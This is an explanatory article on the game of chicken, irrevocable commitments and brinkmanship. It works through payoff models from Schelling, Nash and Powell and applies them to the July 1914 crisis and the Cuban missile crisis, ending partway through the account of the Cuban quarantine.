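# Brinkmanship and collisions between incompatible irrevocable commitments

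## The game of chicken and the advantage of being unable to turn back

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way, but both suffer their worst outcome if neither does. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses face. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, use it to model strikes, price wars and nuclear crises. A player can gain by destroying some of his own options, because a driver who visibly cannot swerve leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing.

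A *commitment* is a step of that kind. It removes one's own later options, or attaches penalties to them, to change what others do. An *irrevocable commitment* is one that nobody can withdraw, whatever they learn later. The danger is that both sides may try this. If each makes itself unable to yield before either sees what the other has done, the result is a *collision*, in which the two sides are bound to incompatible demands and the damaging outcome follows.

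### The payoffs

Suppose that two drivers each get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If they crash, each loses C, where C is greater than 1. The table lists driver A's payoff first.

| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A stands firm | 1, −1 | −C, −C |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver stands firm and the other yields. When A stands firm and B yields, A already has its best result, and B would rather lose 1 than lose C. The same reasoning holds with the roles reversed. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could gain by standing firm while the other swerved. The payoffs favor neither driver, and each prefers the equilibrium in which the other yields.

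In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Let p be the probability that B stands firm. A's expected payoff is (1 − p) − pC from standing firm and −p from yielding. A will choose at random only if these are equal, which requires p = 1/C. By the same reasoning, A also stands firm with probability 1/C, so both stand firm with probability 1/C². With C = 10, each driver stands firm one time in ten, and 1 percent of races end in a crash.

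By this calculation, the probability of a crash falls as the crash gets worse, from 25 percent at C = 2 to one in ten thousand at C = 100. The expected loss falls more slowly, because the rarer crash does more damage. It equals 1/C, or a tenth of a point at C = 10. These figures are a benchmark more than a forecast, since they assume that both drivers know C and randomize at exactly the right rate. They also describe a single race. Drivers who repeatedly ran the 1 percent risk at C = 10 would be more likely than not to have crashed by the 69th race.

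### Where the image came from

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1959) compared the dare with the nuclear policy of East and West, which he called "brinkmanship", a term he took from John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. Russell described two very fast cars driving at each other along the white line of a long straight road, with the first driver to leave the line met by a shout of contempt. He blamed both sides for playing at all. He thought statesmen might survive a few rounds, but sooner or later they would come to dread the loss of face more than annihilation. In the table, the loser's payoff of −1 would fall below −C. Neither driver would have a reason to swerve, and the game would no longer be chicken.

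Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, was more interested in how one might win. In *On Escalation* (1965), he described a driver who gets into the car drunk and, once it is moving fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. An opponent who sees this has to swerve. Kahn recognized that the tactic fails if the opponent is not watching or has also thrown out his steering wheel.

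Kahn called the wider family of tactics the "rationality of irrationality", a term that appears in the selection from his books in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010). In a 1962 passage from the same selection, he imagined an adversary who announces that "one of us has to be reasonable" and that it will not be him. Kahn granted that such a person bargains from strength, especially with thermonuclear weapons. He did not think the United States, as a democracy with democratic allies, could copy him.

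### Why weakness can be strength

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had already explained why a missing steering wheel might help. Between the least a seller will take and the most a buyer will pay lies a range of prices that both prefer to no sale. At any price in that range, at least one of them would have conceded more, and the other knows it, so logic alone cannot settle the price. Schelling argued that "weakness is often strength" because one side can settle the price by voluntarily and irreversibly sacrificing some of its freedom.

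His main example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows that the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would still gain $4,000 by buying at $16,000, but at any higher price the forfeit would exceed his gain, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows of the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price.

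For this to work, the seller must know about the commitment and believe it. A buyer's agent whose board has authorized $16,000, and cannot meet again for months, is in a strong bargaining position only if the seller knows about the board. The bet is less binding than it seems. The third party collects nothing if the sale falls through, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling suggested betting with many people, which would make it too expensive to buy them all off.

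Lastly, the buyer must commit first. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. There the first firm offer ends the bargaining, so the buyer loses if the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the winner leaves the other party the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

He then supposed that members of the same society bargain by letter. The vow binds a writer when he signs, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may therefore sign while the other's letter is still in the mail, which binds them to incompatible positions and prevents a sale. The collision in this example results solely from the *observation lag*, the time between one side's commitment and the moment the other side can verify it.

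Schelling expected people to see the danger and hold back because of it. But he also noticed that a party known to be unreachable has an advantage, because news of a rival's commitment cannot stop him from making his own. Someone who wants to win may therefore prefer a longer lag in communication.

The chicken table gives a rough estimate of how much safety the fear of a collision provides. Suppose each driver decides whether to lock the wheel before the race, without seeing the other's decision. If only one has locked, the other sees this and yields. If neither has, they race as before, playing the random equilibrium. Let q be the probability that the opponent locks. Locking then has an average payoff of (1 − q) − qC, and waiting has an average payoff of −(1 − q)/C − q. The two are equal when q = (C + 1)/(C² + 1), which is about 11 percent for C = 10.

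Both drivers then lock their wheels and crash in about 1.2 percent of races. Another 0.8 percent end in an ordinary crash, so the total risk is about 2 percent, double what it was without locks. Each driver's expected loss also doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. If both drivers would have swerved without locks, the risk instead rises from zero to 1 percent. In both versions, fear of a collision leads the drivers to leave the wheel unlocked about nine times in ten, but having the option to lock it still makes both of them worse off.

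### Demands that just fit

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) modeled bargaining in a way that makes failure seem marginal. In his model, now called the Nash demand game, two players state their demands at the same time. Each player gets what he asked for if the demands are compatible; otherwise they reach an *impasse*, and each gets only what he would have without an agreement.

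With $100 to divide, every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, whether it is 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. So is a pair of demands for the whole $100, since neither player can gain by asking for less. To choose among them, Nash made the limit slightly uncertain, so that the players could not be sure which demands would fit, and then let the uncertainty shrink toward zero. This procedure selects the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains, which is an equal split if both value money in the same way. The demands just fit, and the chance of an impasse shrinks along with the uncertainty. In the 1953 model, each player also first chooses the harm he will do if the bargain fails, and Nash assumed that the player could not back out of this threat.

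Bargaining is again very similar to chicken if the players can ask only for 60 or 40. A demand for 40 always succeeds, while a demand for 60 succeeds unless the other player also asks for 60. In the random equilibrium, each player asks for 60 one time in three, so one bargain in nine fails. This is far more often than the drivers crash at C = 10, because losing a sale is less bad than a head-on collision.

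In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) objected to giving both players exactly the same powers and then building a theory on the symmetry. He compared this to a foot race in which everybody runs equally fast and knows it, so every race is a tie and nobody has a reason to run. He also examined how talks between such players would end. If a bell closes the talks at midnight, there must be a last moment at which a player can still enter an offer. Even after hours of open discussion, the players must make any offers at that moment without seeing each other's.

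Schelling then added a turnstile through which a player can leave the room but not return, while his latest recorded offer still stands. The player who first records a favorable offer, makes sure the other has seen it and leaves wins. With two turnstiles, both players may leave at the same time. Schelling called the resulting stalemate an interesting possibility, but wrote that "we do not need to be obsessed with the possibility of ties". Economists later built formal models in which such ties are a main reason bargains fail. How much they matter in practice is an empirical question that depends on how often both sides are able to commit themselves irrevocably.

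### Bluff, shared risk and commitment

Writers on conflict often use the word "chicken" for three moves that differ in how much freedom a party still has afterward.

A bluffing driver says he will not swerve, but he still can. Miller (2005), in *Bargaining Tactics*, a set of university lecture notes, lists acting drunk and claiming that one's car is crash-proof as examples. When both drivers are bluffing, they can still swerve at the last second, but they lose credibility. People cannot always tell whether they are bluffing or committed. Schelling described a buyer who feels firmly resolved because he is sure the seller will give in, but who may not know what he would do if the seller refused.

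Brinkmanship proper works through a risk that neither side fully controls. Disaster is possible for as long as the confrontation lasts, and either side can end the confrontation by yielding. Schelling later called this the threat that leaves something to chance. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis in this way, with both sides as players. A 2 percent chance of disaster each day compounds to about 18 percent over ten days. In the chicken race in the 1955 film *Rebel Without a Cause*, an example recalled in the New Statesman, one driver has made no commitment to keep going but goes over the cliff because his sleeve has caught in the car door.

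Someone who makes an irrevocable commitment cannot yield later. If two drivers have both locked their wheels, a crash is certain, even if each sees the other's locked wheel a minute beforehand. In a contest of shared risk, either driver could still swerve during that minute.

Many real commitments are less absolute than a locked wheel. They impose a *revoking cost*, which is what a party loses by backing down from a demand it has announced. A union leader takes on a revoking cost when he tells members to vote him out if he settles for less than he demanded. In the chicken table, a driver with a revoking cost of r loses 1 + r instead of 1 by yielding to a firm opponent. If the alternative is a certain crash, he will keep his pledge only if 1 + r is larger than C. At C = 10, a driver with a revoking cost of 5 will still swerve, but one with a revoking cost of 10 will not. The buyer's $5,000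 forfeit passes the equivalent test because it is larger than the $4,000 he stood to gain.

### What makes a collision likely

A *commitment device* is anything that makes a commitment binding, such as a public pledge, a contract, an automatic system or program code. Devices differ in how difficult they are to set up. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they do have are ambiguous or unreliable. The scarcity of good methods has probably prevented some collisions. Occasionally, one party's use of a device prevents the other from using it. In one of Schelling's footnotes, the first driver with visible insurance against every contingency gets the right of way, because no company will then insure the other driver.

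A commitment device that sometimes fails makes a threat weaker. But it also leaves a way out when two commitments collide, so people may use it more freely.

The speed of commitment matters mainly relative to the observation lag, the time it takes each side to learn what the other has done. Two governments that each need a month to bind themselves and a day to learn what the other has done will seldom bind themselves at the same time, but two parties that need a second to commit and an hour to find out can easily do so.

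If both parties have already made incompatible commitments, the outcome depends on whether they can reverse them. Both then want a way out, but Schelling pointed out that different ways of undoing a commitment lead to different settlements. The parties may therefore fail to agree on which way to use.

A commitment gives one side an advantage only if the other side can see it. A driver who locks the steering wheel without the other driver noticing takes on all the danger and gains nothing. Publicity can also create the commitment, because a negotiator can stake his reputation only in front of an audience. Schelling noted that two parties who both fear a stalemate may therefore agree to bargain in secret.

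## July 1914: ultimatums, alliances and mobilization timetables

On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo. Less than six weeks later, Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and its ally Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia without interference, Russia wanted Serbia to remain a sovereign state, and each had the support of an ally. Both sides took steps that were hard to reverse. The war killed millions of people and brought down the monarchies of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia.

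The July 1914 crisis is the leading historical candidate for a real collision. It counts as a collision in a game of chicken only if both sides had bound themselves so firmly that neither could yield, and both preferred backing down to fighting a general war. Historians disagree about whether each condition was met.

### Germany's assurance and the ultimatum to Serbia

Germany made the first commitment. On July 5, Kaiser Wilhelm II received Szögyény-Marich, the Austro-Hungarian ambassador in Berlin. Szögyény-Marich (1914) reported to Vienna in *The "Blank Check"* that Austria-Hungary could count on Germany's full support, even if war with Russia followed. The Kaiser thought Russia was "not at all ready for war" and said it would be regrettable to miss such a favorable moment. He still had to consult his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who soon gave the same assurance.

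German leaders set no limit on what Austria-Hungary might do. According to *Germany's Blank Cheque to Austria-Hungary* (Mulligan, 2015), they expected a rapid strike that would present Europe with a fait accompli. They also expected the Tsar to stay out, because his army was not ready and he would not want to protect a state accused of harboring an archduke's assassins. Bethmann considered a European war possible but not probable, and thought that if one had to come, 1914 would be better than several years later. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) calls this policy a "calculated risk".

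Germany could have withdrawn the assurance, but only by deserting an ally that had already acted on it. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, defended the decision in his recollections, *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen*, written in November 1914. He argued that if Germany had abandoned Austria-Hungary, it would have faced the same enemies alone a few years later. When a European war became probable in late July, Bethmann and the Kaiser tried but failed to amend the promise.

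The other governments did not know about the assurance. On July 24, the German Foreign Ministry told its ambassadors to deny that Germany had known of Austria-Hungary's demands in advance. Secrecy suited a plan for a quick local victory, but it also meant the assurance could do little to deter Russia.

Austria-Hungary waited until July 23, then gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands that its officials had worded so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia was to suppress anti-Austrian publications and societies, dismiss officers whom Austria-Hungary would name, and let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder investigation on Serbian soil. The Austro-Hungarian envoy in Belgrade had orders to leave unless Serbia accepted unconditionally by 6 p.m. on July 25. All the major governments soon knew about the deadline, so Austria-Hungary could not settle for less without a public retreat.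 It refused several requests for more time. Serbia's reply accepted many of the demands, at least on paper, though historians disagree about how much it really conceded. The envoy left, and Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28.

The Austro-Hungarian army still had some room to change direction. According to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, its chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether Russia would fight. Until then, he could stop or reroute the trains without losing much time, but after that he risked having most of his army on the wrong front.

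### Russia mobilizes, cancels and mobilizes again

Mobilization meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by rail. Russia's ministers met on July 24 and 25, before Serbia had replied. They decided to stand by Serbia even if this meant war, and approved secret preparations that would speed up mobilization when the order came. In the main essay of Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg takes the secrecy as evidence that Russian leaders knew the risk, since they could have taken harmless steps openly. As late as July 29, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

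On July 29, Moltke (1914) warned the chancellor in a memorandum, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, that Russia would be ready to advance a few days after it announced mobilization and that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Russia openly mobilized the military districts facing Austria-Hungary, hoping to make it stop. Schelling described the resulting dilemma in *Arms and Influence*, in passages collected in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026). Full mobilization might provoke Germany to mobilize too. Partial mobilization would not threaten Germany, but Russia could not convert it into full mobilization, so Russia would be exposed to a German attack.

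Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilization on July 29 and canceled it the same evening. His foreign minister, Sazonov, his war minister and his chief of staff were appalled because they believed delay could lead to disaster on the battlefield. *July 30th, 1914* (2014), an entry in a blog on the war, recounts that Sazonov pressed him again the next afternoon and that the Tsar gave in shortly after 4 p.m. At 1 a.m. that day, the Kaiser had warned him by telegram about "the dangers and serious consequences of a mobilisation". Helfferich cited this telegram in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*, a pamphlet that argued the German case, as proof that Russia knew it was choosing war.

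The Tsar did not know how much his partial mobilization had already changed Germany's position. German leaders had held to their course because they thought Russia was bluffing. By Trachtenberg's account, Bethmann stopped believing this when he learned of the partial mobilization on July 29. On the same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned that Britain would probably enter a continental war. At 3 a.m. on July 30, Bethmann told Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated solution, writing that "we must decline to let ourselves be dragged by Vienna" into a world war. But his recent messages to Russia had been warnings. About half a day after the telegram to Vienna, the Tsar ordered general mobilization.

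France gave mixed signals. *On This Day*, a chronology of the war, records that France kept its troops 10 kilometers behind the German border on July 30. At the same time, the French advised Russia to continue its preparations while claiming to slow them.

German leaders learned of Russia's general mobilization on July 31. They demanded that Russia halt its military measures within 12 hours and that France say within 18 hours whether it would stay neutral. To comply, Russia would have had to throw its army into confusion while Austria-Hungary continued to mobilize. It refused, and Germany declared war on August 1. The British ambassador in Berlin still argued that Germany should hold back, because Austria-Hungary and Russia were ready to talk. According to his report, which *A Popular History of The Great War* reprints, the German foreign secretary replied that all would have been well if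 Russia had not mobilized against Germany. On August 2, Germany demanded free passage through Belgium. It declared war on France the next day and invaded Belgium on August 4, and Britain then entered the war.

### A plan with almost no room to wait

Russia could mobilize and then hold its army behind the frontier, but the German plan left Germany almost no room to do the same. The plan allowed six weeks to defeat France before the slower Russian army became dangerous (Sass, 2014, *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*). Each day of Russian mobilization therefore reduced the time available in the west.

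France had strong defenses on its border with Germany, so Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, had planned to go around them through Belgium and the southern Netherlands. Moltke left the Netherlands out to avoid making another enemy. His right wing therefore had to squeeze through a narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border, so he needed to capture the Belgian fortress of Liège by surprise. He also wanted its railway undamaged. He scheduled the attack for August 5, the fourth day of mobilization. On the first day, a division was to enter Luxembourg and secure the railways there.

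A timetable like this is a commitment device because it removes the option of mobilizing and then waiting. It was poorly designed to influence other governments, because the attack on Liège depended on secrecy, whereas a driver who throws out his steering wheel wants the other driver to see it. Germany's rivals did know that Germany needed to move fast in the west. Trachtenberg argues that this is why Russia made its secret preparations, hoping to get so far ahead that the German plan would fail. The timetable thus gave Russia a reason to start early rather than yield.

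The General Staff had chosen this rigidity in peacetime. Moltke recalled that the staff had repeatedly considered a defensive war and always rejected it, because it wanted to carry the fighting into enemy territory as soon as possible. Yet some of the staff's own studies had concluded that surrounding and annihilating the French army was "absolutely unachievable", according to the historian Stig Förster, whom Trachtenberg cites.

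### The evening of August 1

The Kaiser ordered mobilization at 5 p.m. on August 1. Moltke's account in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen* is the main source for what happened next. He wrote it while ill and without notes, and warned that it might contain errors. He had also just lost his command, which gave him a reason to defend his conduct.

Moltke was returning to his office when he was ordered back to the palace. Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had telegraphed that Britain would promise to keep France out of the war if Germany took no hostile action against France. The Kaiser and Bethmann were delighted. "So we simply march the whole army to the east," the Kaiser said. Moltke answered that this was impossible because deploying a million men took a full year to prepare and could not be improvised. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men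 without supplies. The Kaiser replied sharply that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated Austria and France, would have given him a different answer.

Moltke also objected on strategic grounds. France was already mobilizing, and he did not believe that Britain could stop it from attacking the German army from behind once it turned east. He asked for temporary control of the French fortresses of Verdun and Toul as a guarantee, but the others thought this would show distrust of Britain. They eventually compromised by agreeing that the army would deploy as planned, mostly in the west, and that Moltke could then transfer as many troops to the east as the Kaiser wanted. In their reply to London, they accepted the offer but explained that the deployment on the French border had to go ahead for technical reasons.

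Bethmann then insisted that German troops stay out of Luxembourg, because occupying it would threaten France. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser told an aide to stop the division at Trier. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation of the order. At 11 p.m., the Kaiser summoned him again and showed him a telegram from King George V, who knew of no British guarantee. "Now you can do what you like," the Kaiser said, and Moltke sent the division into Luxembourg.

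Moltke was probably right that Germany could not turn its whole army around that night. But the Kaiser stopped the first step of the invasion by telephone, hours before it was due, and Moltke accepted that the army could stand on the French border without attacking. It is unclear how long it could have stood there, with the surprise attack on Liège only four days away. Moltke was convinced that the Kaiser would not have signed the mobilization order if Lichnowsky's telegram had arrived half an hour earlier. The halt lasted until a later telegram from London ended the Kaiser's belief in the British offer, and the railways played no part in ending it.

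### Did leaders lose control?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor is the best-known advocate of the view, as Ham summarizes it in *War by train timetable*, that railway timetables "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Schelling more carefully described mobilization as machinery that was hard and dangerous to stop once it was moving. A country prepared for war by taking the same steps it would take to launch one, so an enemy could not tell caution from aggression. Schelling also thought that leaders had not understood the system, and quoted the historian Michael Howard on the "bland ignorance among national leaders" of its simple mechanics.

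Trachtenberg rejects this picture. In an earlier article, *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, he had argued that leaders understood what mobilization meant and accepted the risk. Moltke's memorandum of July 29 supports him, because it sets out the whole chain in advance:

- Austria-Hungary invades Serbia, finds itself facing Russia as well, and has to mobilize its entire army.
- This makes a clash with Russia inevitable, and Germany has to mobilize to support its ally.
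- Russia mobilizes its remaining districts, says that Germany is attacking it, and secures the support of France.

Each of these alliance promises was a *conditional commitment*, meaning that what it required depended on what another party did. One decision could therefore set off several others. Two days before Germany sent its ultimatums, Moltke predicted in a memorandum to Bethmann that the resulting war would destroy almost all of European civilization for decades unless a last-minute miracle prevented it. General Dobrorolsky, who headed the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that war was already "a decided thing" after the ministers' decisions of July 24. Trachtenberg considers this too extreme, and Dobrorolsky's recollection, published in 1923, is weaker evidence than Moltke's memorandum, which was written during the crisis.

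Trachtenberg has another objection to the idea that the soldiers interrupted a promising negotiation. He argues that until the last days no government gave much thought to how a settlement could satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia sovereign, and that governments took up the question only because military measures had made war likely. Steps dangerous enough to convince an opponent could also start a war. He still largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut the talks short, and thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently.

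In his reply to Trachtenberg in the same forum, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited victory over Serbia, because it might be the last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. If he is right, the crisis was never a game of chicken. Stephen Schuker takes a similar position, and Bethmann later admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war". Bethmann's attempt to restrain Austria-Hungary on July 30 fits this reading less well. So does the delight at Lichnowsky's telegram, although the Kaiser and Bethmann were pleased that evening by the prospect of fighting only Russia, not of peace. German leaders also disagreed with one another and changed their minds, so no single ranking of outcomes describes "Germany" throughout the crisis.

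More recent work has moved away from Taylor's view without settling who was most to blame. Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, notes that scholars have challenged the older idea that strict mobilization schedules caused an inadvertent war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) emphasizes the danger of Russia's early preparations. Otte's *July Crisis* (2014) blames the failings and miscalculations of individual leaders more than the alliance system. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, war was not inevitable, and some statesmen sought mediation until the last moment while others were willing to risk a European war for the sake of a local one.

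### Speed, and what the governments could see

The governments of 1914 locked themselves in one after another, unlike Schelling's bargainers, whose letters cross in the mail. German leaders had evidence of Russia's secret preparations within about four days and learned of its general mobilization within a day. Military decisions were fast mainly compared with diplomacy. When Grey was ready, on July 31, to promise that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, Germany had already learned of the Russian order. Luigi Albertini, who wrote a classic history of the war's origins, regretted that Grey had not acted six or seven days earlier.

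Governments could see each other's armies moving more easily than they could judge each other's willingness to compromise. The closest thing to a blind commitment came on July 30, when Russia ordered general mobilization without knowing that Bethmann had changed course. By contrast, when Germany made its decision the next day, its leaders knew that Russia had mobilized and what would follow if Russia rejected their ultimatum.

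A player in a game of chicken who sees that the other is committed should yield. Germany did not, partly because its generals believed that yielding would do Germany more harm with every day. Moltke thought that if Germany waited, Russia could invade at any time and make a later German mobilization impossible. A government that believes this may prefer war now to a concession that leaves it defenseless, so its opponent's commitment gives it a reason to attack.

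Much of this fear rested on the mistaken belief that warfare favored attackers. Van Evera (1984) points out that machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had given defenders a large and growing advantage, while Europeans increasingly believed the opposite. Schelling imagined the major powers of 1914 as islands separated by a hundred miles of rough water, where the same technology would have favored the country under attack. There, a government could have waited for an answer to its last telegram without fearing that the delay would lose it the war.

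## The Cuban missile crisis: raising a risk that neither side fully controls

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. Each government wanted the other to give way but regarded nuclear war as far worse than backing down. The crisis therefore fits the game of chicken better than July 1914, when some German leaders may have preferred war to a concession. The Cuban crisis ended after thirteen days in a partly secret bargain. Neither President John F. Kennedy nor the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had made an irrevocable commitment to fight. Much of the danger came from ships, aircraft and local commanders that neither leader fully controlled.

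### Threatening a chance of disaster

A nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate would be suicidal, so few people would believe a threat to launch one over a lesser matter. If both sides can retaliate, it might seem that neither can use its arsenal to coerce the other. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, a US defense research institute, studied how to make threats plausible when carrying them out would harm the threatener. His 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four methods: the threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by not carrying out the threat, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational.

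Schelling's solution was the threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government threatens a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. Dixit and colleagues quote his comparison with climbers at the edge of a cliff. If the edge is clearly marked and the ground firm, a climber cannot frighten the other by approaching it, because nobody would believe he was about to jump. If there are loose pebbles and gusts of wind, standing closer makes a fall more likely, so he can frighten the other climber without wanting to fall.

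A government can create such a risk by starting something it might lose control of, such as a blockade, a military alert or a limited battle. The risk has to be high enough to make the opponent yield but low enough for the government to bear. Suppose Khrushchev would yield to avoid any risk above 10 percent, while Kennedy would accept up to 15 percent. A 12 percent risk would then work. If the two limits were reversed, Kennedy would have to back down before the risk was high enough to make Khrushchev yield. Even when a suitable level exists, the government still has to keep the risk near it.

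### How much risk is worth running

Suppose that standing firm wins if the opponent yields and brings disaster if he does not, while yielding has the same result in either case. Let p be the chance that the opponent stands firm. The average payoff from standing firm is (1 − p) × win + p × disaster. This is better than yielding only while p is below the *critical risk*:

(win − yield) / (win − disaster)

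If winning is worth 1, yielding 0 and disaster −9, the critical risk is 10 percent. If disaster is worth −99, the critical risk falls to 1 percent.

The term "critical risk" comes from Ellsberg. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies it to a government deciding whether to launch a surprise nuclear attack or wait, where it means the probability of an enemy attack above which waiting is no longer worthwhile. The fraction has the same form as in chicken, but a high value is safer in Ellsberg's problem because the government will wait through ambiguous warnings, whereas in chicken it is more dangerous because the government will hold out longer.

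Ellsberg warned against placing unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. They would be useful in a US first strike, but the Soviet Union could easily destroy them by attacking first, so each side would need less evidence of an impending attack to justify striking first. The Jupiter missiles that the United States placed in Turkey were of this type, and their removal later became part of the settlement over Cuba.

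If each of five steps in a crisis carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all five is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 percent. The total risk is about 9.6 percent, just below the critical risk in the example. A sixth step raises the total risk to 11.4 percent, above the critical risk, so a leader who knew in advance that winning would take six steps should yield at once.

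However, leaders decide one step at a time, and the risks they have already survived don't affect the next decision. With the same payoffs, another step with a 2 percent risk is worthwhile if the opponent is more than about 18 percent likely to give up after it. Two leaders who each believe the other is that likely to give up can push the total risk past 10 percent through steps that all seemed reasonable at the time.

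### Powell's contest of resolve

In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987), the political scientist Robert Powell used game theory to model what happens when each state knows its own critical risk but not its opponent's. A later version, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003), defines a state's *resolve* as (w + s) / (w + d), where w is its gain from prevailing, s its loss from submitting and d its loss from disaster. This is the same as the critical risk, with the losses written as positive numbers.

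In the 2003 model, the risk of disaster rises as long as the crisis lasts, and each state chooses how much risk it will run before it quits. Suppose state A would stop at 5 percent and state B at 3 percent. B quits when the risk reaches 3 percent, and A wins if disaster has not already struck. Both have run the same 3 percent risk. Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid.

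If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state cannot win, so it has no reason to run any risk before yielding. Both escalate only if each thinks the other may give in first. As the crisis continues, each learns that its opponent is more resolute than it expected, until one decides that the risk is too high and the chance of winning too low.

A state holds out longer if it is more resolute or if its opponent believes it is. A tough reputation can therefore compensate for weak resolve. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) presents a model in which the states bargain in sequence and the more resolute state may lose. Clearing up misperceptions may even make the crisis more dangerous.

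Disaster can happen in equilibrium, even though both states are rational and neither wants it, if events escape control before one of them quits. The risk they run is usually well below their resolve, because holding out longer improves the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less, and a state with a resolve of 10 percent runs a risk of about 1.5 percent. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real crisis. The risk is greatest when it is unclear which state is more resolute.

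Powell also cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff on the speed of escalation. If crises become dangerous more quickly, states quit sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. This is reassuring about faster weapons and decisions only if leaders can see the risk rising and stop in time. Making a disaster less damaging may not make states safer. Powell concluded that a US missile defense, unless it was extremely effective, would probably raise the risk of a nuclear strike on the United States, because the country would press its interests harder.

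The standard models largely ignore military strength, an omission that *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) sets out to correct. Forces that put more pressure on an opponent may also raise the risk of nuclear war. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, examined how this risk depends on the length of a conventional war. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

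n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, n is the rate at which accidents lead to a nuclear exchange, and α scales the rate at which the war ends conventionally. If α is five times n, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 4.8 percent between equal armies, but 1.8 percent if one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. Fear of an accident can therefore lead a government to use more force, so that the fighting ends sooner. Schram uses this to explain the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian Revolution in 1956.

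### The speech and the quarantine

Khrushchev sent about 40 missiles to Cuba, some with a range of 1,100 miles and others 2,200. The Soviet Union had very few missiles at home that could reach the United States. According to Dixit and colleagues, whose narrative draws on Soviet and American records, he expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, and planned to use them afterward to press for a settlement over Berlin.

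A US spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14 and 15. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for almost a week while his advisers, known as ExComm, debated how to respond. The military chiefs wanted a large air strike. On October 20, ExComm voted 11 to 6 for a naval blockade. The government called it a "quarantine" because international law required a declaration of war for a blockade.

Kennedy announced the quarantine on television on October 22 and demanded that the Soviet Union withdraw the missiles. The speech committed him publicly to their removal but set no deadline, so he could wait, but Khrushchev could also stall while work on the sites continued. Kennedy recognized the problem the same day. By October 25, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, was warning that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing".

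Both sides were more cautious at sea than in their statements. Khrushchev called the quarantine banditry and said his ships would ignore it. But the Presidium, the top Soviet decision-making body, ordered the ships carrying the most sensitive cargo to stop or turn around. The US Navy let a tanker through and searched a freighter, the *Marucla*, only briefly. The Soviet commander in Cuba had orders to resist an attack by every means except nuclear weapons. The Presidium twice drafted orders that would have let him use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion, but canceled both before sending them.

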